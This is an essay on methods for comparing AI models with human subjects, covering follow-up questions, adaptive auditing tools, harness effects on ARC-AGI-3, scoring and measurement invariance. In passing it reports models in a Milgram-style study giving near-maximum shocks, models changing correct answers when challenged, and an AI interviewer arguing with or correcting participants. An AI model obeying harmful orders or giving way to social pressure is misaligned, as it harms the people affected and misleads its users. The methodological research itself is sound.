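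Milgram's script standardised the response to a refusal, but apparently not the response to a participant who kept pressing the switches and neglected the rest of the task. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram’s obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) reports Kaposi and Sumeghy's analysis of 136 recordings. For each shock, participants were supposed to read out a question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the switch and read out the correct answer. Fully obedient participants got at least one of these steps wrong in 48.4% of cases, often by reading the next question while the victim was screaming, and the experimenter rarely corrected them. Participants who eventually quit made such mistakes in 30.6% of cases. Timing may partly explain this difference, since mistakes became more common once the protests intensified, and people who quit early missed much of that stage.

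Software can also break a follow-up script by retrying answers that are in the wrong format. The Brief's *Do AI chatbots obey harmful orders under pressure?* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Pihlakas and Dagohoy tested 11 open models with a version of Milgram's procedure. Most reached or approached the maximum shock before refusing. Some refused without using the required format, so the software tried again and sometimes got compliance.

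The retry acts as an extra prod that only refusers receive. Even if the retry puts no pressure on the model, it can inflate the measured compliance rate, because each attempt is another random draw. Suppose a model gives the shock in 20% of attempts, the software can't read any of its refusals, and the software allows three attempts. The model will then appear to comply in 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, of cases, compared with 20% if its refusals were readable. The script should therefore count an unreadable refusal as a refusal. If the software has to ask for the right format, it should do so after every kind of unreadable answer.

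### A follow-up is also a stimulus

In *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025) tested whether a follow-up changes what people say afterwards. They randomly divided 2,243 online participants into five groups. The topics were whether undocumented immigrants should have a legal way to stay in the United States and whether higher tariffs would be good for the country.

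One group answered a multiple-choice question on each topic. A second group also had to explain each answer in response to the fixed question "Why do you hold this position on this issue?" A third had a short interview with an AI about each answer. All three groups answered the multiple-choice questions again later in the survey. The remaining two groups began with the AI interview, and one of them got no multiple-choice questions during the interview stage.

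On immigration, the share of people who changed their answer was 6 percentage points higher after the fixed "why" question than in the group with no follow-up, and 13 points higher after the AI interview. On tariffs, it was 3 points higher after the "why" question, which could be chance, and 8 points higher after the interview. The changes tended towards the extremes of the scale, though the average movement was tiny.

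This is a conference draft about political opinions, but its fixed question is almost the same as the wallet script's "Why?". If the tester asks "Why?" between the two stages, giving reasons may influence the answer to stage 2, and the measured effect of the news about the owner will include that influence. The tester should ask it after stage 2, unless the study is about the influence of giving reasons.

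Repeating a question can influence people even when they don't have to explain anything. In Piaget's conservation task, an adult shows a child two equal rows of counters, asks whether they have the same number, spreads one row out and asks again. Young children often say that the longer row now has more. In 1974, Rose and Blank left out the first question, and children made fewer mistakes. Samuel and Bryant also found in 1984 that children did better when asked only once. A child who has just answered correctly may take the repeated question as a sign that the adult wants a different answer. If so, the standard task partly tests how a child interprets adults' questions, an auxiliary task demand.

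Asking "Are you sure?" sends the same signal more openly. In the 2023 FlipFlop experiment, Laban and colleagues gave models classification tasks and then challenged their answers with questions like this. The models changed their answers in nearly half the cases, and their accuracy fell on average. Those models are long out of date, so the result is mainly useful as a warning. Developers may have trained later models to resist such challenges, or to give way more politely, so testers should measure the effect on the model they are testing.

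That measurement needs a baseline, because a model may also give different answers when nobody challenges it. Suppose it says it would return the wallet in 80% of new sessions and keep it in 20%. Two independent answers will then differ 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%, of the time. If the model changes its answer in 32% of sessions after "Are you sure?", the challenge may only have prompted a second answer. Answers within one conversation aren't independent, though, because the model can see its first answer. A better control is to repeat "What do you do?" in some sessions and ask "Are you sure?" in others. Studies of people need the same control, since some people's answers also changed between the two strict interviews in Conrad and Schober's household study.

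Where there is a right answer, the fall in accuracy is also a poor measure of how easily a subject gives way. Take questions with two possible answers. If a subject gets a share a of them right and then changes a share f of all its answers, right and wrong alike, its new accuracy is

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)f

With f = 0.3, a subject that starts at 90% falls to 66%, while one that starts at 50% stays at 50%. Both give way equally often, but the first switches mostly from right answers to wrong ones, while the second switches equally in both directions. A model that starts with a higher score than people will therefore look more easily swayed than they are, even if it gives way just as often.

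### The branching problem

If the tester asks "Are you sure?" only when a subject says they would keep the wallet, the follow-up compares selected groups. The invented example below has 100 people and 100 model sessions. Of the people, 50 are settled on returning the wallet, 30 are settled on keeping it, and 20 are undecided. The model sessions are spread equally over ten wordings. Under eight of these the model is settled on returning the wallet, and under the other two it is undecided. Undecided subjects choose each answer equally often and change it when challenged, while settled subjects never change theirs.

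| | Would return it | Change if challenged | Would keep it | Change if challenged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Model | 90 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Both groups contain exactly 20 undecided subjects. The model sessions that would keep the wallet are all undecided, while most of the people who would keep it are settled on doing so. A tester who challenges only the keepers will therefore find that 25% of the people change their minds, compared with 100% of the model sessions, and the model will wrongly appear far easier to talk into honesty.

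The simplest remedy is to ask the follow-up question every time, regardless of the first answer. In the example, 20 people and 20 sessions then change their answers, so the false difference disappears.

The overall figure can mislead too. Suppose instead that in both groups, 10% of those who would return the wallet change their answer when challenged, as do 50% of those who would keep it. Then 26 people change their answer (6 + 20) but only 14 model sessions do (9 + 5), because fewer model sessions started with keeping the wallet. The total also combines subjects who switched to the less honest answer, keeping the wallet, with subjects who switched to returning it.

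A researcher can avoid mixing these by writing a rule for each branch. A subject who would return the wallet might get "Would you still return it if that took you the whole afternoon?", and one who would keep it might get "Would you still keep it if you knew the owner's name?" Each subject then has a reason to reconsider. But the two questions may not be equally strong, so it makes sense to compare people with models only within a branch. Answers that fit neither branch, such as "It depends", also need a rule, and testers must apply it in the same way to people and models.

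The third remedy is to analyse the results by first answer, reporting how many subjects gave each answer and how many of those changed. This gives the right result when 10% of returners and 50% of keepers change in both groups, but in the example with undecided subjects it produces the misleading figures of 25% and 100% again. The researcher therefore needs to know how settled the subjects were before the challenge. For the model, she can run stage 1 many times under each wording, which would show that two of the wordings produce an even split. People could rate their certainty before they hear the follow-up, although doing so might make them reconsider.

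It also helps to choose at random who gets the challenge. Half the keepers could get "Are you sure?" and the other half a neutral repetition of the original question, so that any systematic difference between the halves is due to the challenge. The result still applies only to the keepers of that group, and with ten of them it would be very imprecise. At a rate of 10%, the researcher would need about 1,000 sessions to get 100 keepers.

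### The case for adaptive questions

A fixed script tests only what its author thought to ask about. A model might, for example, keep the wallet only after three particular remarks in a particular order. With 20 plausible remarks at each step, there are 8,000 possible sequences, and a fixed script tries one of them. An adaptive tester can immediately follow up on an odd phrase in the first answer. Williams faced the limits of a fixed script when a man demanded that he check on the victim and Milgram's script had no reply.

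This is the reasoning behind automated auditing tools. In Anthropic's Petri, the researcher describes a situation to investigate, an auditing model plays the user and improvises the conversation, and another model scores the transcripts. Anthropic's Bloom starts with a description of a behaviour, generates many scenarios that might bring it out, and estimates how often it occurs. A developer who wants to know whether a model will ever help with something dangerous will learn more from this kind of search than from asking the same ten questions again.

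Adaptive interviews with people also turn up things that researchers didn't expect. In *Conversations at Scale* (Geiecke and Jaravel, 2025), an AI interviewed 466 Americans about what gives their lives meaning, with instructions to let them raise the topics themselves. The interviewees wrote 142% more words than people who filled in ordinary text boxes. They mentioned looking after pets, which a fixed list of options might well have left out, as often as religion and spirituality.

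Austin and colleagues compare AI interviews with a fixed follow-up more directly. Participants interviewed by the AI wrote 70 more words about immigration and 57 more about tariffs than those who got the fixed "why" question, more than doubling the length of their answers. On average, they also gave 0.75 more reasons about immigration and 0.63 more about tariffs. The group that began with the AI and then answered the multiple-choice questions took a median of about 14 minutes, compared with under 7 minutes for those questions alone. Satisfaction with the survey hardly differed.

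It isn't clear how much of this gain comes from adapting the questions. The AI was allowed up to three follow-ups on each topic, and sometimes asked more, while the comparison group got only one. Three fixed questions might have produced much of the same material. Geiecke and Jaravel cite a study by Cuevas and colleagues that supports this possibility. People in that study preferred an AI interviewer to one that always asked the same follow-ups, but they didn't give it richer answers.

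### What adaptive questions do to comparability

Two subjects who go through adaptive interviews take different tests, even if the interviewer has the same instructions both times. Austin and colleagues found that their AI interviewer broke its instructions in about half of the interviews. In over 95% of these cases it asked two questions at once, which is fairly harmless, although only a little over 60% of participants answered both. More seriously, it seemed to correct people in about 6% of interviews and argue with them in about 5%. A language model produced these counts, and a closer look suggested that the last two were too high.

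An auditing tool has a further problem, because its task is to bring out a behaviour. Gibson quotes Darley's view that Williams saw his role as "doing whatever was necessary" to keep participants giving shocks. An auditing model with a similar aim will push harder when a subject resists, so more resistant subjects get a harder test. If it finds the behaviour in model A but not in model B, the reason may be only that it happened to try the right approach on A. Giving every subject the same number of turns and attempts makes the comparison fairer but doesn't make the questions equivalent.

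Adaptive testing is good evidence that a behaviour can occur, but weak evidence that it occurs more in one group than in another. The comparison is even weaker when it involves people, because few would sit through even ten of an auditor's conversations, while a tester can run a thousand with a model in an afternoon.

### A fixed core with an adaptive part after it

A researcher who wants both kinds of evidence can begin with the fixed script and add an adaptive part at the end, so that the adaptive conversation can't affect the scripted answers. When Austin and colleagues put the AI interview before the multiple-choice question, support for letting undocumented immigrants stay was 0.35 points higher on a seven-point scale than in the other groups, although there was no such effect on tariffs.

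That applies to the whole core, not just to each question in it. In the group that had the AI interview after each multiple-choice question, the interview about the first topic came before the question about the second. For the wallet script, the tester should collect the answers to both stages and all the fixed follow-ups before improvising. Nothing a subject says afterwards should change the scores for the core, even if it shows that they misunderstood stage 1. The researcher can report the misunderstanding separately and correct the script for next time.

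The adaptive part also needs limits. Barari and colleagues allowed their chatbot at most one follow-up per question, because earlier research suggested that too many could discourage people from answering. Limiting turns also gives each group a similar chance to reveal something new. Models can easily get more chances than people, because the tester's software can copy the conversation at the end of the core and continue it in fifty different ways, while a person can continue it only once. If the researcher uses all fifty continuations and finds strange behaviour only in the model, people may have had fewer opportunities to show it.

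Researchers can test a discovery from the adaptive part by turning it into a new fixed probe. For example, if a model keeps the wallet once somebody mentions that the police are corrupt, the researcher can add that statement as a third stage and give it to new participants and in new model sessions. Geiecke and Jaravel did something similar in a study of how people thought new American policies would work. They collected explanations in AI interviews, then tested them in a multiple-choice survey with a different sample. Using new subjects matters because the researcher noticed the original conversation for being unusual, and it may have been a fluke.

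## Matching instructions, practice, tools and scoring

A person and a model can get the same script in the same stages and still take the test under different conditions. The person may have had a practice question and a chance to ask what the buttons do, while the model had only an instruction to answer with a single number. Researchers disagree about what it means to match these conditions, and this matters most when something trivial for people is difficult for a model.

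### Identical conditions or equal demands

Ivanova's simpler default is to give models and people identical conditions, for practice as well as instructions. If people can do a task without any training on the spot, a model has to do it without examples in its prompt for its performance to count as human-level. For tools, Burnell and colleagues give the example of a test of memory for historical events. If a system can use a search engine, the test measures only how well it searches. They would at the very least give the human participants a search engine too, which makes the comparison fair but means it no longer compares memory.

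Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, propose a different rule: people and models should face similar auxiliary task demands. Unequal demands have long been a problem for researchers who compare people with animals. An animal that ignores a mark on its body in front of a mirror may be unable to recognise itself, or it may not care about the mark.

Millière and Rathkopf count a requirement as an auxiliary task demand only if it lowers performance, and whether it does can depend on the subject. A tester who follows this rule may therefore have to give models and people different conditions.

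### A dispute about nested sentences

In the invented sentence "The keys that the man holds are rusty", the verb "are" belongs to "keys", although another noun and verb come between them. Nesting more clauses inside the first makes the right verb harder to find. Millière and Rathkopf describe a 2022 study by Lakretz and colleagues in which people did better than language models on difficult sentences of this kind.

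Lampinen then pointed out that the people had received substantial instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received the sentences with no preparation. When Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. They also did well on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced, although there are no human results for those sentences.

Millière and Rathkopf use this case to argue for equal demands, but it supports identical conditions just as well, since only one group had practised. Ivanova cites Lampinen's paper in support of her rule. The case also shows that "identical" is hard to apply literally. A person in training makes mistakes and learns from the feedback, whereas a model with examples in its prompt reads correct answers. Someone has to judge whether the two kinds of preparation are equivalent. An improvement in the model's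 score doesn't show that they are, because too much help would also improve it.

### Asking for a judgement or reading off probabilities

The two rules conflict in an experiment by Hu and Frank, which Millière and Rathkopf also describe. Hu and Frank wanted to know whether models are sensitive to grammar. One method was to show a model two numbered sentences, "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", and ask which was better English. The other was to ask nothing and calculate how probable the model found each sentence. A sentence's log probability is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

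log P(sentence) = log p(t₁) + log p(t₂ | t₁) + log p(t₃ | t₁, t₂) + …

The model passes if the grammatical sentence gets the higher total. The two sentences differ in one word, so the comparison mostly reflects that word and not how rare the vocabulary is overall.

The two methods gave different results, and those from the second were often better. Hu and Frank concluded, and Millière and Rathkopf agree, that answering a question about grammar is an auxiliary task demand, because a model can be sensitive to grammar without being good at judging sentences on request.

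Researchers cannot measure such probabilities directly in people. A researcher who accepts the conclusion would therefore have to question the people and measure the models directly, which breaks the rule of identical conditions. This is reasonable for finding out whether a model has the ability at all, but less suitable for comparing the size of the two groups' scores, because they would come from different measurements.

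The method also transfers badly to the wallet script. A tester could compare the probabilities of "I would hand it in" and "I would keep it", but these partly depend on how common each phrase is. Users of a model get its written answers, so those are what a test of its tendencies should record. (As Hua and colleagues' work on rigid scoring shows, probabilities can mislead in tests of ability too.)

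### When a subject performs a different task

Psychologists use the n-back task to measure working memory. A subject sees letters one at a time and says whether each matches the letter n steps earlier. Gong and colleagues gave the task to GPT-3.5, found that performance fell sharply between 1-back and 3-back, and concluded that the model had a working memory capacity of about three items, similar to that of people.

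Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, suspected that some models hadn't understood the instructions. They used Gong and colleagues' material, 50 sequences of 24 letters for each version of the task, and had the models name the letter they were comparing with the current one. The named letter shows which version of the task a model was doing, as well as whether it was right. After "k, f, k", for instance, a model doing 2-back compares the last k with the first k, and a model doing 1-back compares it with f.

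The weakest model, Qwen 1.5 14B, named the right letter 9% of the time on 2-back. It did the 1-back task instead, almost perfectly throughout, so it hadn't forgotten the letters. Gemma 2 27B started with 2-back and drifted into 1-back about halfway through. When Hu and Lewis replaced its earlier answers with 1-back answers, it became more likely to continue with 1-back, so its own mistakes had probably led it to switch tasks. Llama 3.1 70B was right 99% of the time on 2-back and still 57% of the time on 10-back.

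A psychologist who saw a participant do 1-back throughout would conclude that the participant had misunderstood and would explain again. Human studies often build this in, with short practice rounds before the test. Hu and Lewis tried the same with models. They presented four-letter sequences and gave feedback after every answer, and the test began once the model had got two answers in a row right. These are the retrieval accuracies with the original preparation, a full worked sequence, and with the human-style practice:

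| Model | 2-back, worked sequence | 2-back, practice | 3-back, worked sequence | 3-back, practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 9% | never passed | 8% | never passed |
| Gemma 2 27B | 57% | 61% | 36% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99% | 99% | 93% | 62% |

Qwen failed the practice ten times, which fits the idea that it never understood the task. Llama clearly understood the task when it got the worked sequence, but copying the human procedure cut its 3-back accuracy by a third. The practice rounds, including any wrong answers, may have interfered because they stayed in its context. Whatever the reason, testing Llama after the same practice as people would have measured something other than its memory.

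All these models are old, and current ones are unlikely to confuse 2-back with 1-back. They may still misunderstand harder instructions, so it is still worth checking whether a subject's answers match those it would give if it were doing some other task.

### The argument for adapting conditions

The case for different conditions has three premises:

1. A difference in results reflects the subjects only if nothing else affects one group more than the other.
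2. Identical conditions can be harder for one group for reasons unrelated to what the test should measure.
3. The tester can remove this extra difficulty by changing the conditions for that group, without changing what the test measures.

Conclusion: where identical conditions are unequally demanding, the tester should adapt them.

Premise 1 is little more than a definition of comparability, and Llama's result on 3-back supports premise 2. Premise 3 is much less secure.

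Millière and Rathkopf describe another dispute, about letter puzzles. For example, if ABC becomes ABE, then MNO becomes MNQ, because the last letter moves forward two places. Webb and colleagues found that models matched or beat the average person on puzzles like this. Lewis and Mitchell then reordered the alphabet, found that the models did worse, and took this as evidence that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version requires counting through an unfamiliar list, which models did badly unless they could run computer code.

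If reasoning by analogy means noticing that the last letter moved two places, counting is an auxiliary task demand, and letting the model run code is a fair way to remove it. But if it also includes applying the same move to new material, counting through the new letter order is part of the ability, and the code does some of what the test should measure. People have to keep track of the steps too. Further experiments can show how much counting lowers a model's score, but the researcher still has to decide whether the model should be marked down for it.

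Premise 3 also assumes that the tester knows when to stop. Usually the only sign that she has removed a demand is a higher score, so she may keep rewriting the prompt until the score rises. Suppose she tries ten prompts, and the model's true scores under them are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of the ten will on average be 7.7 points above the mean. If people got a single set of instructions, the model gains that much from the search alone. Tuning then biases the comparison in the model's favour, the opposite of the bias from an unfair format.

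Psychologists often revise their instructions over many years of watching people misread them, so a model that gets the same text is taking a test tuned for people. This is a fair reason to tune the model's prompt equally, but not to tune it without limit. The tester could allow the same number of revisions for each group, make those revisions using practice items that don't count towards the result, and fix both versions before the test begins.

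In a test of tendency, the tester has even less to guide the tuning. Millière and Rathkopf recognise a demand by its effect on performance, but the wallet script has no correct answer against which to measure performance. If a model keeps the money under one prompt and returns it under another, the tester can't tell from the answers which prompt hid its real tendency. The tester should therefore adapt the prompt only on the basis of things that do have right answers, such as whether the subject understood the story. After all the scored questions, the tester can ask both groups how much money was in the wallet and what they learned about the owner. If the model often gets this wrong in a pilot, the tester has a reason unrelated to honesty for changing the presentation.

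### How far recent studies adapt their instructions

In *Can GPT replace human raters?*, Mangiaterra, Al-Azary and colleagues (2025) had GPT models rate 687 metaphors, such as "Sarcasm is a knife", on qualities like familiarity, and compared the results with people's ratings from earlier studies. They gave the models the instructions from each original study and changed them as little as possible, removing practical details, such as which key to press, and adding a request to answer with the rating alone. They avoided prompt engineering so that the models' answers would remain comparable with people's.

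The wording was therefore nearly identical, but the software limited each model answer to a single token, so a model had to produce its rating immediately, without writing anything first, while a person could think before choosing a number. Millière and Rathkopf treat such limits on computation as another auxiliary factor, separate from the demands of the task. Their example is an experimental model that processes a sentence in repeated internal steps. The model had to fill in what "were too big" in a sentence about someone who puts glow sticks in jars and has to get larger jars. After a few steps it preferred "jars", and after more steps it preferred the correct answer, "glow sticks". Rating a metaphor's familiarity probably needs less thought than this, but a moral dilemma might need more.

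A researcher can also test models with the human wording first and an adapted version second. Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, where 211 students and several models rated everyday, sarcastic, idiomatic and other sentences on a scale from 1 to 10. In the first study, four models got the same instructions as the students. The second study added a request for a one-sentence justification and a ban on numbers outside the scale.

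The change made little difference for three of the four models. The correlation between GPT-4's ratings and people's rose from 0.74 to 0.76, Gemma's from 0.68 to 0.71 and Mistral's from 0.68 to 0.69. A second measure shows whether sentences that received similar ratings from people also received similar ratings from a model. On this measure, Llama 3.2 fell from 0.49 to 0.19, while no other model changed by more than 0.04. The new instruction gave the permitted range as "[1, 10]", which a small model might read as a choice between two numbers. This is only a guess, but a refinement could add a demand in this way. Bollepally and colleagues report both versions, so readers can see that the refined prompt made Llama look less human and hardly affected conclusions about the other three.

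In *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees*, Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026) adapted the instructions to suit models and gave the same instructions to people. Subjects read a short scenario, such as "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", and answered a yes-or-no question about it. The researchers told both groups to answer in one word because earlier work had shown that models did better under that restriction. People still scored between 94% and 98% in all 12 languages, so the restriction can't have hurt them much. GPT-4o ranged from 59% in Japanese to 94% in Spanish.

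This is the best of the three approaches when it is possible, because it removes a difficulty for models without giving them anything that people lack. It works only if the change is harmless to people, which the tester should check in a pilot.

### The harness as part of the conditions

Even when prompts match, differences in the harness can change what a model remembers. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of turn-based puzzle games in which the player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same private games.

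The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. Between moves, the model keeps any notes it chose to write but loses its hidden reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses older material when the conversation gets long (compaction).

The two headline scores came from different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts. The full results show that this hardly explains the gap:

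| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model did better at the lowest reasoning effort setting with the Provider Adapter than at the highest with the Standard harness. Reasoning effort mattered a great deal when the model lost its reasoning after every move, but very little when it kept it. Researchers measuring the effect of reasoning effort would therefore also get very different estimates depending on the harness.

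Two months earlier, OpenAI had complained about this kind of loss in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It said the official harness discarded the reasoning of its older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after each action, so the model had to work out the game afresh every time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in this result, and it changed both settings together, so the contribution of each is unclear. But ARC Prize's own runs of the newer model are consistent with OpenAI's result.

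The Provider Adapter is probably the better harness for comparing a model with people, because people remember what they were thinking one move ago without writing it down. The scratch pad in the Standard harness is also an aid that ARC Prize's human participants didn't have. However, compaction may preserve details that a person would forget. For ranking models from different companies, the Standard harness has the advantage of giving them all the same interface.

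A harness can help a model so much that it supplies part of the answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general settings that are available to every customer but rejects harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He concedes that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", which he finds acceptable if the settings and costs are clearly reported. An example in The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* supports his distinction. With a hand-made harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% in a known game environment and 0% in an unfamiliar one. The harness evidently did more than remove an auxiliary task demand, because merely restoring the model's memory should have improved its performance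 in both environments.

Mixing harnesses can make a comparison meaningless. A widely repeated claim, which TNW also made in earlier coverage, compared GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%.

The wallet script is too short for compaction to matter, but discarding hidden reasoning could. At stage 1, a model may reason about whether the owner needs the money and then write only "I would hand it in". If the harness discards that reasoning, the model has no record of it when it is later told that the owner is rich, while a person who had the same thought will usually remember it. The tester should keep the reasoning between stages where the interface allows it, and use the same setting for every model.

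### Scoring both groups by the same rule

ARC-AGI-3 also shows how scoring affects a comparison with people. According to The Decoder's account of the launch, the score for each level is

min(1, (h / a)²)

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is a human baseline. At launch, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize's September report defines it as the median among players who completed the level. Suppose the second-best player needed 10 actions and the median player 14. A model that takes 20 actions gets 25% by the first definition and 49% by the second.

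Most people score below 100%. OpenAI estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. This estimate is the right comparison for GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% because it uses the same scoring rule.

Free-text answers need a written scoring rule, as in the Wechsler tests. Moskvina and colleagues accepted "yep" and ignored typing errors but counted "unclear" and "maybe" as wrong, for people and models alike. For the wallet script, the rule must cover answers such as "I'd hand it in, but keep a small reward". If one rater scored the people and another the models, any difference in the raters' strictness would look like a difference in honesty. The same raters should therefore score both, with the answers shuffled together.

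Raters also shouldn't know which answers came from a model. A rater who believes that models merely recite good behaviour may give the same sentence less credit when it is labelled as a model's, and one who admires models may give it more. Blind rating removes the need to predict which way these expectations would push the scores, which is hard to do.

Raters may recognise a model's answers even with the names hidden, because models often write longer answers, with headings or bullet points. The tester can set a length limit for both groups in the script and convert everything to plain text, but shouldn't rewrite the answers, since that could change what they express. Some answers will still reveal their source, for instance by mentioning that the writer is an AI. To check how well the blinding worked, the tester can ask raters to guess the source of each answer after scoring it. If they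 guess correctly far more than half the time, the scores of the two groups are less trustworthy.

Using a language model as the rater saves time but can introduce bias. Ivanova warns that a model may struggle to score the same items that another model struggles to answer. She recommends at least using a different class of model for scoring and checking it against human raters on items of varying difficulty. When comparing models with people, the tester should do this check separately for each group's answers. Suppose both groups give the same number of answers, and 70% of each group's answers are that they would return the wallet. If the scoring model misclassifies 5% of the models' answers and 15% of the people's, with the same error rate for "yes" and "no" answers, the scores will be 68% for the models and 64% for the people. The tester could miss that scoring errors caused this 4-point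 gap by checking only the overall accuracy, which would be 90%.

Exclusions are also part of scoring. Moskvina and colleagues removed and replaced 39 people who left answers out, failed attention checks or took an unusually short or long time. They describe no such screening of model runs. Screening makes sense because a comprehension test can't measure the comprehension of people who aren't reading, but it is fair only if researchers also remove model runs that fail the same attention checks.

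### Why 100 runs are not 100 participants

Moskvina and colleagues tested 40 people in each language and ran each model 40 times, treating every run as a "pseudo-participant". Equal sample sizes are convenient for the statistics, but the two sets of 40 are samples of different things. The people differ in age, education and temperament, and their results are evidence about the population they come from, while the runs are repeated draws from a single model under one set of conditions.

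Let B be the variance between subjects and W the variance between one subject's repeated answers. If n people answer once each, the variance of their average is (B + W)/n. If one model answers n times, the variance of its average is only W/n, because all the answers come from one subject. W/n correctly describes the uncertainty about that model, but it doesn't measure how much other models would differ.

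Suppose 60 of 100 people say they would return the wallet, and the model says it would in 90 of 100 runs. The difference of 30 points is more than five times its standard error, so this model, with this prompt and these settings, almost certainly gives that answer more often than the population does. But the result doesn't show that AI models are more honest than people, just as interviewing one very honest woman 100 times wouldn't show that women are more honest than men.

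To say something about models in general, a researcher has to test several and treat each model as one subject. If five models return the wallet in 90%, 70%, 65%, 55% and 50% of runs, their average is 66%. The standard error of that average is 2.1 points if the 500 runs are treated as 500 participants, but 7.0 if the five models are treated as the sample. With a standard error of 7.0, the models' 6-point lead over people could easily be due to chance. Even 7.0 may be too low, because models from the same company, or with much of the same training data, are not fully independent.

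Repeated runs can still show how settled a model's answers are. Moskvina and colleagues asked every question three times and counted how often a subject was consistently right or consistently wrong. Grok-3 was more consistent than people in 9 of the 12 languages. The researchers mention that people get tired and lose concentration. A model's consistency also depends on its temperature setting, so the difference isn't due only to how settled each group's answers are.

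Mangiaterra and colleagues obtained something like an average over participants without repeated runs. For "Evolution is a lottery", GPT-3.5 gave the rating 2 a probability of 0.768, 3 a probability of 0.195 and 1 a probability of 0.037. Weighting the ratings by these probabilities gives

2 × 0.768 + 3 × 0.195 + 1 × 0.037 = 2.158

This is more precise than a plain "2", and it suits comparison with people's average ratings, which are also rarely whole numbers. But the probabilities describe one model's uncertainty about its next token. When a quarter of people rate a metaphor differently from the rest, it may be because they have encountered it more or less often, and no setting on a single model samples from those differences in experience.

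## Whether the same question measures the same thing

A tester can use the same wording, stages, conditions and scoring for people and models and still get answers that mean different things. A person who rates their willingness to return a lost wallet at 9 out of 10 is probably honest, or wants to look honest. A model may choose 9 because it tends to choose high numbers whatever the question.

### What measurement invariance requires

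The third premise of the argument from identical probes was that the same answers indicate the same trait. This holds only if the question has measurement invariance, which means that

P(answer | trait, group) = P(answer | trait)

for every answer and every level of the trait. Once you know how honest a subject is, finding out whether it is a person or a model shouldn't help you predict the answer.

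Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, explain the idea with a simple model of how a trait produces an answer:

x = c + λθ + ε

Here θ is the subject's level of the trait, and λ, the loading, is how strongly the answer depends on it. The intercept c is the answer to expect when the trait is at zero, and ε covers everything else that affects the answer. Invariance has several levels, and each permits a different comparison:

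- If the same items belong together in both groups, the trait may make sense for both, but their scores aren't yet comparable.
- If the loadings are equal too, a given change in the trait changes the answers by the same amount in both groups, so researchers can compare effects.
- If the intercepts are also equal, they can compare averages.
- To compare how widely the answers spread, they also need the same amount of leftover variation (ε) in both groups.

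In this invented example, people and two models are equally willing to return lost property. Their willingness is 6 at stage 1, and the news that the owner is rich lowers it to 4.

| | How the answer depends on willingness | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 + θ | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Model A | 3 + θ | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Model C | 4 + 0.5θ | 7 | 6 | 1 |

Model A has a higher intercept, perhaps because a text model wouldn't lose any time by going to the police station. It looks 2 points more honest than people, although it is exactly as willing. The drop in its score is still measured correctly because its loading is the same as people's. Model C has the same average as people at stage 1, but the news seems to affect it only half as much. Equal averages therefore don't show that a question works the same way for both groups.

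### Testing for it with people and with models

Researchers can't measure a person's honesty directly, so they need several questions about it. If ten questions all depend on one trait, the answers should correlate in a particular pattern. Confirmatory factor analysis finds the loadings that best reproduce that pattern. To compare 500 Germans with 500 Spaniards, researchers first check that the same structure fits both groups. They then refit the model with the loadings held equal across the groups, and again with the intercepts also held equal. If either constraint makes the fit clearly worse, the questionnaire fails at that level.

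This method does not work for the wallet script, which has only one scenario. With a single question, there is no way to tell a higher intercept from a more honest group.

There are too few models for longer questionnaires. A personality questionnaire with 60 items and six traits has 195 numbers to estimate: 60 loadings, 60 intercepts, 60 amounts of leftover variation and 15 correlations between traits. Five models provide only five sets of answers. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested 56 models, a sample they call large by current standards but small for studying differences between individuals. The standard method needs more respondents than items, so 56 models would be too few for a 60-item questionnaire.

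Some researchers have therefore tried to treat repeated runs of one model as many subjects. In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) gave two personality questionnaires to 365 people and ran each of three GPT models about 400 times, at temperatures between 0 and 1. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, which ruled out factor analysis. On a questionnaire about dark traits such as sadistic cruelty, the other two models' answers showed no sign of an underlying trait. On the more general questionnaire, the expected six-trait structure fitted the human answers only moderately well. Factor analysis produced impossible correlations above 1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and found no solution for GPT-4. Without an acceptable structure in each group, the researchers couldn't test for equal loadings.

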